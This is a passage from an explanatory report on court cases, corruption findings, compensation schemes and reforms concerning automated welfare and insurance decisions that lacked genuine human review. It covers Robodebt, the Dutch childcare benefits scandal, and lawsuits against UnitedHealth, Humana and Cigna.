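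People who disputed a Robodebt debt could get real human review at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In 2016 and 2017 tribunal members repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging. In one decision, on 8 March 2017, the tribunal explicitly found the method unlawful, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The department kept averaging for another two years and eight months.

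Suppose the warehouse worker had taken her debt of A$6,435 to the tribunal and won. The department would have had to cancel the debt, but the decision would not have bound the department in anyone else's case. The software would have kept averaging the incomes of people who had not appealed. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. If it did not appeal, hardly anyone else would have learned why she had won, because the first tier generally did not publish its decisions in welfare cases.

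The department did not appeal the decisions against averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia says the tribunal's first tier made many such decisions while the scheme continued. Tribunal members had full power over each debt that reached them, but they could not stop the department from using averaging.

According to LSJ, the Royal Commission said that nobody systematically reviewed the tribunal's decisions, and that the two departments failed to examine them and raise them with the relevant bodies. The Commission recommended publishing all the decisions and identifying the significant ones. Publication would have given other recipients an argument to use, though it wouldn't have forced the department to stop. It would also have made it harder for the Ombudsman to leave legality out of the report he issued a month after the March decision.

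### Masterton and Amato

The department could not have quietly ignored a Federal Court ruling in the same way. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, went to that court to challenge a debt of about A$4,000, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. After she sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

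Victoria Legal Aid brought another case that June for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to recover a Robodebt debt. On 27 November 2019, before a trial, the Commonwealth conceded that the demand for payment was invalid because the official responsible had no material that could show Amato owed the money. Her averaged tax figure could not establish what she had earned in any particular fortnight. For the same reason, the department had no basis for adding the ten per cent fee or taking her refund.

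The concession concerned the evidence for the debt rather than the use of automation, so it would apply equally to a debt that an officer had calculated by hand in 2015 using only an average. Because of the concession, the court did not have to decide whether anyone had looked at Amato's file or whether the law required it, and officials did not have to testify about why they had thought such debts were lawful.

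### The class action

The law firm Gordon Legal sued on behalf of the people affected, arguing that the Commonwealth had unjustly enriched itself and had been negligent. The two sides settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The Commonwealth agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation but did not admit liability. LSJ puts the separate refunds at more than A$720 million for about 430,000 debts.

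A$112 million divided equally among the roughly 381,000 people who received refunds is about A$294 each, before legal costs. Community Legal Centres Australia calls the payments to most people nominal and says many of those affected did not qualify for the class action. It values the settlement at A$1.8 billion but warns that this sum reflects the size of the scheme rather than the kind of redress people received.

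Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration and said it should have been obvious to senior officials that many welfare recipients don't have steady incomes. But he saw little evidence that officials or ministers had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

He based his view on evidence gathered for a trial that never took place. Two years later the Royal Commission published its findings about the legal warnings of 2014. Gordon Legal used the new evidence to reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and caused harm. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

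The later agreement provides more than four times the original compensation, which suggests how much the evidence about officials' knowledge strengthened the claim. But this agreement also avoided a trial, so no court has tested the misfeasance claim against individual officials, although the Royal Commission made findings about what they knew.

### The Dutch court that upheld full reclaims

Judges did hear Dutch parents' cases, but for years ruled against them. The Council of State held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her entire contribution was entitled to no benefit. It also held that the benefits office had to reclaim the full overpayment, whatever the effect on the family. A judge could therefore have accepted that the single mother in the earlier example had paid most of her contribution and still upheld the demand for €14,400.

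On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned both positions. It held that a parent who had paid part of the childcare costs could keep a corresponding part of the benefit, and that the office could reclaim less after weighing the consequences for the family. The court did this by reinterpreting the existing law, without waiting for parliament to change it.

In November 2021 the judicial division of the Dutch Council of State published a study of its own part in the scandal. The division concluded that it had kept to the strict interpretation of the rule for too long. Its judges had the authority to interpret the rule themselves, whereas an Australian aged care assessor who thinks a funding level is too low has to follow a rule set by someone else.

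The earlier rulings are therefore poor evidence that officials had reviewed the cases properly. They show that the demands were consistent with the court's reading of the law at the time. They were also a poor test of the risk model, because parents argued about contracts and receipts and could hardly challenge a risk score they didn't know existed.

### Why Medicare law blocks some claims

Patients with Medicare Advantage plans usually have to finish a long appeals process before they can sue. An independent reviewer reviews the denial and, if the patient asks, reviews it again. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

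None of the patients suing UnitedHealth and Humana had completed all four stages of appeal. They allege that the insurers made this practically impossible by issuing a new denial whenever a patient won, and by paying the few claims that got far enough to risk a ruling. Sharon Merkley, a Humana member, allegedly received seven denials of the same care within 30 days, each after a successful appeal, and five more after a later hospital stay. If this is true, winning an appeal protected her even less than winning at a tribunal protected a Robodebt recipient, whose debt stayed cancelled. The judges in both lawsuits assumed for the time being that the allegations were true and excused the patients from finishing the appeals process.

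A patient who gets past that obstacle may still find that federal law preempts, or overrides, her claim. Congress has given the federal standards for Medicare Advantage priority over state law, except for state rules on licensing and insurer solvency. Until late 2003, federal standards overrode only state rules inconsistent with them. Judges now ask whether a state claim would regulate the same subject as a federal standard or frustrate that standard's purpose.

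Suppose a patient sues under a state ban on unfair business practices, arguing that it is unfair to let software decide when her nursing care ends. To rule for her, a judge would have to use state law to set a standard for coverage decisions. Federal rules already govern how plans make those decisions, so the judge would dismiss the claim even if her allegations were true. The federal requirement that a physician or other suitable professional review a medical necessity denial thus makes it harder to sue under state law over the lack of such a review.

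A claim for breach of contract can avoid this problem. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. If a member proves that software made the decision instead, the company has broken its promise whether or not she needed more care. A judge can compare the promise with what happened without deciding what Medicare should have covered. A patient who wants to sue may therefore find this promise more useful than a binding federal regulation.

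But the sentence doesn't specify what a physician must read or how long the review must take. UnitedHealth could argue that a physician who approved a coordinator's recommendation after a minute had made the decision. The judge in the Cigna case rejected a similar argument, but that case involved different policies and law.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The families' amended complaint made seven claims under state law. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith, which forbids either side from depriving the other of what the contract was meant to provide. He permanently dismissed four of the other five, including those for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can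 Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025).

At this stage a judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that nH Predict caused anyone's denial. UnitedHealthcare insists that medical directors, not artificial intelligence, make the decisions (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

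UnitedHealth then tried to narrow the case. Tunheim refused to let it seek reconsideration but confirmed that the families could sue only over broken terms in the plan documents. The company next proposed limiting the first stage of discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, to the eight named plaintiffs (Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) summarises the dispute). If it had then shown that physicians decided those eight cases, it might have ended the lawsuit without revealing how it handled thousands of others. A magistrate judge rejected the plan in September 2025.

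The two sides were soon arguing again about what UnitedHealth had to disclose. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, gave the families much of what they wanted:

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of nH Predict | Records of its development, aims and expected benefits, including whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
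| Pressure on staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017 | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Documents on nH Predict from the company's AI Review Board, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on the expected savings | Company-wide revenue and profit |

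The staff records could be the most useful evidence for judging human review, because they could show whether anyone lost a job solely for missing naviHealth's length-of-stay target. The source code would be less useful because it could show why the program predicted 17 days for a patient, but not whether a doctor felt free to allow 20.

In the March order, the magistrate judge decided only which documents were relevant, and expressly left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge wrote that a Senate report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but this was not a finding. UnitedHealthcare moved this work to naviHealth only during 2021, and the Senate staff did not establish that nH Predict caused the increase.

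UnitedHealth's position on nH Predict is not entirely clear from the rulings. According to Tunheim, the company denied using the program at all. In the later dispute over documents, it argued that it had not used the program until July 2019, which implies that it used it afterwards. Tunheim was summarising a footnote in a company filing, and the company may have denied only that the program makes coverage decisions, not that staff use it.

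The families must now persuade the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave them until 14 September to disclose their expert evidence on certification. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the families in the named cases paid about $220,000 for care themselves.

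UnitedHealth sought permission to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from recovering damages by arguing that a price approved by a regulator was too high. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the company asked more than a year after the deadline. The defence could matter if the families seek part of their premiums back, arguing that they paid for decisions by physicians and did not get them.

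### The lawsuit against Humana

Humana members sued in December 2023, a month after the UnitedHealth families. They made eight claims, then conceded that federal law blocked three. In the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued in August, the judge dismissed those three and a claim under North Carolina's unfair competition law. The claims for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud survived. (One sentence in the opinion says federal law blocks the unjust enrichment claim, but the judge's reasoning and the final order say the opposite.)

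Tunheim thought that all the claims against UnitedHealth ultimately arose from denied care, but the Kentucky judge thought that most of the claims against Humana concerned a service the members had paid for and not received, an individual assessment by medical professionals. On that theory, even a member who never fell ill could have a claim, and the proposed class for the contract claim includes everyone who bought one of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans.

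This makes the case easier to bring but may reduce what each person can recover. Suppose a member paid $600 a year in premiums, and a plan without individual assessment would have been worth 5 percent less. Her loss would be $30 a year, even if she had also paid thousands for a nursing home. To recover the nursing home bill, she would have to show that Humana should have covered the care, which would raise the Medicare questions that the contract claim was meant to avoid.

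The promise may also be harder to enforce than UnitedHealthcare's. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes one of the promises at issue as working with members' doctors to help them "get the most appropriate care", which doesn't specify who makes the coverage decision. The Kentucky judge adopted Tunheim's reasoning about contracts, but Tunheim's case involved a sentence that named physicians. Humana also argued that the plan document was not a contract. The judge rejected this because the document describes itself as "part of our contract with you".

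The ruling did not settle whether Humana's staff could depart from nH Predict. The members allege that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who did. Later that month, the *Agreed Order Regarding Extension of Time for Defendant to File Answer* (2025) from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky addressed Humana's request for two more weeks to respond formally to the allegations. In 2026, HEALTH CARE un-covered still described the lawsuit as active.

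### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The California lawsuit over PxDx relies mainly on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefit plans, and on California's unfair competition law. It does not involve Medicare Advantage. In March 2025 the judge dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits under ERISA. According to Cigna, he also dismissed three patients' claims for other remedies under ERISA and their claims under the California law. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

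The surviving part of the case concerns how Cigna made its decisions. The judge refused to count the push of a button as a medical director's decision, and his ruling comes closer than the other two American rulings to defining what a promised review must involve. But he was interpreting Cigna's policies, and he made no finding about what its doctors did. Cigna denies violating ERISA and has said the lawsuits over PxDx rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

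The patients now have far more evidence than the journalists had. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. A company representative had testified in April, and seven more people had given evidence, including at least one of the patients. The two sides were sharing Cigna's witnesses with *Snyder*, a Connecticut class action that also concerns PxDx. Testimony under oath could confirm or correct what former Cigna doctors told reporters anonymously, although most of the evidence is not public.

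By then the filing named only two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. On 30 October the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026). Few people would hire a lawyer over a single $350 bill like Nick van Terheyden's. The size of the class is plausible, since Cigna's doctors refused about 150,000 PxDx claims a month in early 2022. At that rate they would refuse 3 million in 20 months, though one patient could have several refusals.

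To have their case approved as a class action, the patients must show that the members' claims have enough in common to decide together. If Cigna's doctors hardly ever opened a file, a court could establish this for all members at once. But it would need each patient's medical records to decide whether their test was necessary. The patients therefore have a reason to focus on the missing review, and they could win even if no one established how many refusals were wrong.

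Under the timetable proposed in August, Cigna would respond to the request by 11 January 2027 and the patients would reply by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Findings, admissions and allegations

No judge in these lawsuits has found after a trial that a promised human review did not take place. The Australian cases ended in concessions or settlements and the American ones have not reached trial, so the lack of such a finding doesn't clear the agencies and insurers.

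| Case | What a court has decided | What the defendant has admitted | What remains alleged or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Amato's averaged debt was invalid, in orders both sides agreed to | The official had no evidence capable of supporting that debt | Whether officials committed misfeasance, and whether the lack of a human check was itself unlawful |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The law allowed partial benefits and smaller reclaims | The tax office has conceded that officials did not know why the model selected an application, though not in these court cases | Whether officials' checks of flagged applications amounted to real review |
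| UnitedHealth | The contract claims can proceed | By implication, it has used nH Predict since July 2019 | Whether the program replaced physicians' decisions, and whether managers punished staff who disagreed |
| Humana | The contract, good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud claims can proceed | It uses AI with a "human in the loop", according to a statement to the press | Whether staff had to follow nH Predict |
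| Cigna | Pressing a button does not satisfy the policies' promise of a decision by a medical director | It uses PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary | Whether its doctors examined the claims, and whether they averaged 1.2 seconds on each |

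## Political consequences, repayment and public trust

No court has decided whether particular officials knew Robodebt was unlawful when they ran it. Any accountability for the people behind it has therefore come through parliament, their employers and an anti-corruption commission. In the Netherlands the whole cabinet resigned, and the state has since compensated tens of thousands of parents, possibly including many it had not wronged.

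### An apology and workplace sanctions

Scott Morrison authorised work on the Robodebt proposal as a minister in February 2015 and was prime minister when the scheme collapsed. In June 2020, while the class action was still running, he apologised in parliament for any hurt or harm caused by the way the government had dealt with the debts.

The Australian Public Service Commission investigated whether federal public servants had broken their code of conduct. By June 2024 it had found breaches by four serving and three former officials, and seven cases were still open, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. When it finished that September, it had found 12 people in breach, including two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Agency heads could reprimand, fine or demote people who still worked for them, but not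 those who had left.

### From a refusal to two corruption findings

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in a chapter the government kept sealed. Eleven months later the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate. Its reasons, reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, were that the Royal Commission had already explored the six people's conduct, that significant new evidence was unlikely, and that the anti-corruption commission could neither punish anyone nor compensate the recipients.

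The Inspector of the NACC, who oversees the commission, received more than 1,200 complaints about this refusal, according to Great Southern Herald's *Robodebt corruption watchdog to reconsider decision not to investigate referrals*. The Inspector's 2024 report, *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals*, focused mainly on what the commissioner did after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six referrals. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided that all six deserved investigation, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the investigation from April 2025. The commissioner took no part in it and saw no drafts, according to NACC (2026).

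Kilgour's report, published on 11 March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, and cleared the others. Both findings drew on admissions the two officials made during the new investigation, so the commission had been wrong to expect little new evidence.

The finding against Withnell concerns a promise of human review made inside the government. He was a general manager at the Department of Human Services, which wanted to build the system but needed the agreement of the Department of Social Services, whose lawyers had warned about averaging. According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, Withnell told Social Services officials that staff would mainly assess cases by hand and use averaging only as a last resort, as they had for decades.

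He knew his department could not do this. It expected 867,000 interventions over three years but had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, or 90,000 in all. Some recipients would settle the matter themselves online. But if 60 percent failed to respond, as in the department's 2015 pilot, about 520,000 cases would still need an officer. The investigation found that excluding automatic averaging would have made the system "physically and economically untenable". The department could have seen the problem before the software existed by comparing the planned caseload with the number of investigators.

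The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell deliberately misled two officials at the other department. It was not satisfied that he also meant to mislead the cabinet committee that approved the scheme, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new law was needed.

The finding against Wilson concerns her misleading answers to the Ombudsman in 2017. She told his office that the 2014 legal advice was about a different proposal and that her department no longer thought the law had to change.

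### Why nobody faced prosecution

Kilgour made her findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. She concluded that the evidence a court could use was too weak to justify referring either official to prosecutors. Witnesses before the anti-corruption commission must answer even if they incriminate themselves, but prosecutors can't use the answers against them. Withnell admitted in the investigation that he had always known the proposal involved averaging. Kilgour thought that without this admission there would be reasonable doubt about what he knew.

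The Royal Commission had accused Morrison of allowing cabinet to be misled, but Kilgour disagreed. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) quotes her as saying that ministers were expected to rely on their departments' advice, and that the departments had failed to tell him a new law was necessary. Ministers had heard in February 2015 that the law would have to change, but the cabinet paper a month later said that it wouldn't. Kilgour did not accept that Morrison should have realised the paper was misleading.

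Monash Lens objects that this lets ministers escape responsibility by saying nobody advised them. The objection is strongest for a minister who received conflicting advice and could have asked which version was right. But Kilgour had to decide whether the minister was corrupt, and the objection doesn't show that he was.

Other critics wanted public hearings. Kilgour held the hearings in private because the law allows public hearings only in exceptional circumstances, and she thought publicity might prejudice a later prosecution. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* replies that the state of New South Wales has convicted prominent politicians after its anti-corruption body questioned them in public. Kilgour's report sets out the evidence for each finding, so the public can check her reasoning, although it could not watch the witnesses being questioned.

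There is also a dispute about what the Royal Commission had recommended. Michael West Media's *The ‘Robodebt Six’ and the NACC deception* (2026) attacks Kilgour for writing that the Royal Commission had not referred anyone to her agency for prosecution. The Royal Commission's announcement of July 2023 said that the sealed chapter recommended referrals for "civil and criminal prosecution". The two statements may both be accurate, because Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) says that the Royal Commission also sent allegations to the federal police and other bodies. The government released the chapter the day after Kilgour's report, and the Attorney-General told parliament that all these investigations had ended.

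Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017 over a false debt, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She later called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### The Dutch cabinet's resignation

Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the Dutch benefits office, resigned in December 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the parliamentary committee reported, but the ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party gained a seat in the election already scheduled for that March, and he led the next government.

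The Finance Ministry reported its own tax office to prosecutors in 2020 over possible discrimination. In January 2021 the Public Prosecution Service declined to open a criminal investigation, because the tax office shared the state's immunity and there was too little to suggest that individual officials had committed crimes. The data protection authority later imposed fines on the Finance Minister, which one part of the state paid to another.

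Sandra Palmen, the legal adviser whose 2017 memo had recommended compensating the Eindhoven parents, later became the state secretary in charge of the repayments.

### Repaying the parents

Parents could apply until the end of 2023. Officials made a quick first check, then fully assessed whether the tax office had wronged the parent and how badly. A parent whose claim is accepted gets back any benefit the office wrongly reclaimed and receives at least €30,000 in total. The state also cancels the parent's public debts and deals with private ones.

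The figures below come from Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, which describes the situation in February 2026, and its *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, from March 2026.

| Stage | Number of parents |
|---|---|
| Applied | About 69,000 |
| Recognised as victims | Over 43,000 |
| Objecting to their full assessment | About 7,400 |
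| Claimed for additional damage | About 19,000 |
| Received payment for additional damage | About 3,300 |
| Waiting for the committee that assesses actual damage | About 9,000 |

Parents had received just over €40,000 on average after the full assessment. For 43,000 parents that comes to at least €1.7 billion. The whole scheme costs much more, because that sum excludes compensation for additional damage, payments to children, help from municipalities and administration.

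Additional damage covers losses such as a house or a job. The committee would have needed 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000 parents, so the government asked them to choose one of two faster routes, which start from standard amounts. A parent with unusual losses can still ask for an individual calculation afterwards, but it may produce a lower figure. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the government's September progress report, says that the newer route had picked up speed. Only about 50 parents had completed it by March.

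### Did the state recognise the wrong parents?

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the Finance Ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC relied on internal emails and memos and on seven sources who had worked closely on the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and the mistake had delayed help for real victims. If the number is right, nearly half of all recognitions were wrong and the state paid those parents at least €600 million.

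The mistake seems to have arisen because the people assessing claims assumed for years that the tax office had stopped parents' benefits without first warning them or asking for evidence, which would have been unfair. The tax office had a record of the letters it had sent, but the government's auditors examined it only in 2025. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the state's lawyer says the auditors found the record "correct and complete". For some parents, it includes repeated requests for proof sent before the office demanded money back.

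The ministry did not expressly deny NRC's account, but said that nobody could reach a sound conclusion about the number of cases without reassessing every file. That is a fair objection to the figure of 20,000, since seven insiders can be right about a faulty assumption without knowing exactly how many cases it affected. But the government has no plan to find out how much it wrongly paid and won't ask for the money back. The parents concerned can still claim for additional damage.

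A ruling by the court for the central Netherlands shows how a record of past letters can change a case. The tax office had reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from a mother for the years 2006 to 2009. She had sent evidence late for the early years, and for 2008 and 2009 the office said nothing showed that her children had attended childcare. The repayment scheme later recognised her as a victim, and her family received more than €690,000. Two of her children, now adults, sued for more than the €8,000 and €10,000 they had each received. The court found from the letters that the office had repeatedly asked for proof, and concluded that "with the knowledge of today" the office had not been biased against the family. The children's lawyer called this reasoning too simple and expected to appeal.

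An accurate record of letters proves that the office sent them, but not that a parent received and understood them or that an official read her reply. The benefits office also sometimes lost parents' documents. The mother did not object at the time and repaid the debt over eight years. Welingelichte Kringen takes this as a sign that she found the debt reasonable. She may have, but people also repay wrongful debts when they see no way to contest them.

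A court in The Hague reached a very different result on 25 November 2026, when it ruled for another mother's three children, who had sued the state for their own losses. The tax office had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight benefit years, part of it rightly. It seized her wages in 2017, leaving her €1,359 a month, and she said she had twice lost her home because of the debts. The state had accepted liability towards her and paid her €197,092, while each child had received between €6,000 and €8,000. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes the judgment.

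The court held that the rules on childcare benefit protect the parent who applies, not her children. But the state must weigh children's interests under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and it could have foreseen what such large demands would do to this family. The court therefore found the state liable to the children. It called the case exceptional, so others can't simply rely on the result, and it has yet to set an amount. A week later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling on behalf of three parties in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

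The two judgments are compatible. In the first, the court found no biased treatment of the family, while in the second the state had admitted wronging the mother. Together they suggest that a parent's being on the list of recognised victims is weak evidence of what the tax office did to her.

The dispute makes 43,000 an unreliable count of the people the state wronged. If NRC's sources are right, the number is closer to 23,000, plus any victims who never applied or whom the scheme turned away. The dispute also affects the share of the harm that the risk model could have caused. By a rough estimate, the model selected 7,900 applications, which would be at most 18 percent of 43,000 families or 34 percent of 23,000.

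The main findings about the tax office rest on the model's scorecards, the office's own statements and years of court judgments, so they don't depend on the number of victims. The record of letters from 2007 to 2009 can't show how officials handled the model's flags, because the office didn't start using the model until 2013.

The repayment scheme's review process was also flawed, because assessors examined individual files without a record that could have changed the result. When one assumption fills the same gap in thousands of files, assessors will repeat the same mistake however carefully they read the rest.

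### Reforms to automated decisions in Australia

The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language where they use automation, let independent experts examine the rules in their software and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

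The government says it accepted every Royal Commission recommendation, at least in principle. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek count 56 recommendations in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, while the Royal Commission counted 57. Acceptance has led to little action on automation. Public consultation on a legal framework ended in January 2025, and by November 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had given no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Australia.

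The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own, saying the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on preparing budget measures and answering the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder to hide legal advice from cabinet or an investigator, but they don't require anyone to check an automated decision before it takes effect.

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would legally require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to ask for a review. She had argued in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) that Robodebt resulted from a culture of compliance rather than "a couple of bad actors". In November the House of Representatives was still considering the bill.

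Such a notice could have helped the warehouse worker with the false Robodebt debt, unless she had moved and missed the letter. She would have learned that software had spread six months' pay over a year, and could have asked an official to correct it. The older man with Parkinson's disease would learn why the aged care tool gave him level 4, but a review would change nothing if the reviewer still had no authority to award level 5.

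The bill's effect also depends heavily on how it defines an automated decision. If the definition excludes decisions that an official signs, an agency could avoid the bill's duties by having someone approve the software's results in batches.

The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, addressed this weakness more directly in *Computer Says No*, published on 5 November 2026. The report's eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent body with powers to inspect and investigate. An inspector with access to an agency's records could compare the number of decisions an official signed with the time spent on them, information that a notice to the recipient would not contain. The centre cites the aged care tool as a warning and says it often underestimates people's needs, though nobody has yet measured how often.

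### Trust in decisions that a person has checked

National surveys poorly measure whether these scandals damaged trust. In surveys by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the share of Australians with high or moderately high trust in the federal government rose from 38 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023. The Royal Commission's hearings and report fell between the two surveys. Its revelations are unlikely to have made people more trusting, but voters had also replaced the government that ran Robodebt.

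The number of people affected is also too small to show up clearly in national trust figures. The roughly 381,000 people who received refunds are about 2 percent of Australian adults. If 40 percent of them had trusted the government and all of that 40 percent had stopped, national trust would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A survey that followed welfare recipients over time would be far more informative. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned during the pandemic and shortly before an election, so a change in national trust that year could have had several causes.

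Experiments can isolate the effect of a human decision-maker. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge political decisions made by elected institutions, by an algorithm, or by both together. Participants tended to see decisions by the algorithm alone as illegitimate. They rated joint decisions as highly as those by elected institutions for process and results, but considered the institutions alone more democratic. These were policy decisions, and people may feel differently about a decision on their own rent allowance.

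Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, studied cases closer to those in this report. They showed people short descriptions of public decisions and varied the importance of the decision, the data behind it, the errors it produced and whether a human oversaw the algorithm. Human oversight made the decisions seem more legitimate, especially in important areas such as healthcare and parole. This was true even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors.

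That last result is a reason to doubt public acceptance as a safeguard. If people find a faulty system more acceptable because a human oversees it, an insurer or agency can gain their trust by announcing a review, even if the reviewer cannot change anything.

Neither experiment measured how people react when they learn that the review was nominal. Their trust might only fall to the level it would have had if the organisation had admitted from the start that software decided alone, or it might fall lower. Researchers could test this by describing the same refused medical bill to three groups. They would tell the first group that software had refused it and the second that a doctor had reviewed it. They would tell the third group the same as the second, then reveal that the doctor had spent 1.2 seconds on the bill. If the third group trusted the insurer less than the first, the false promise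 would have damaged trust more than having no reviewer.
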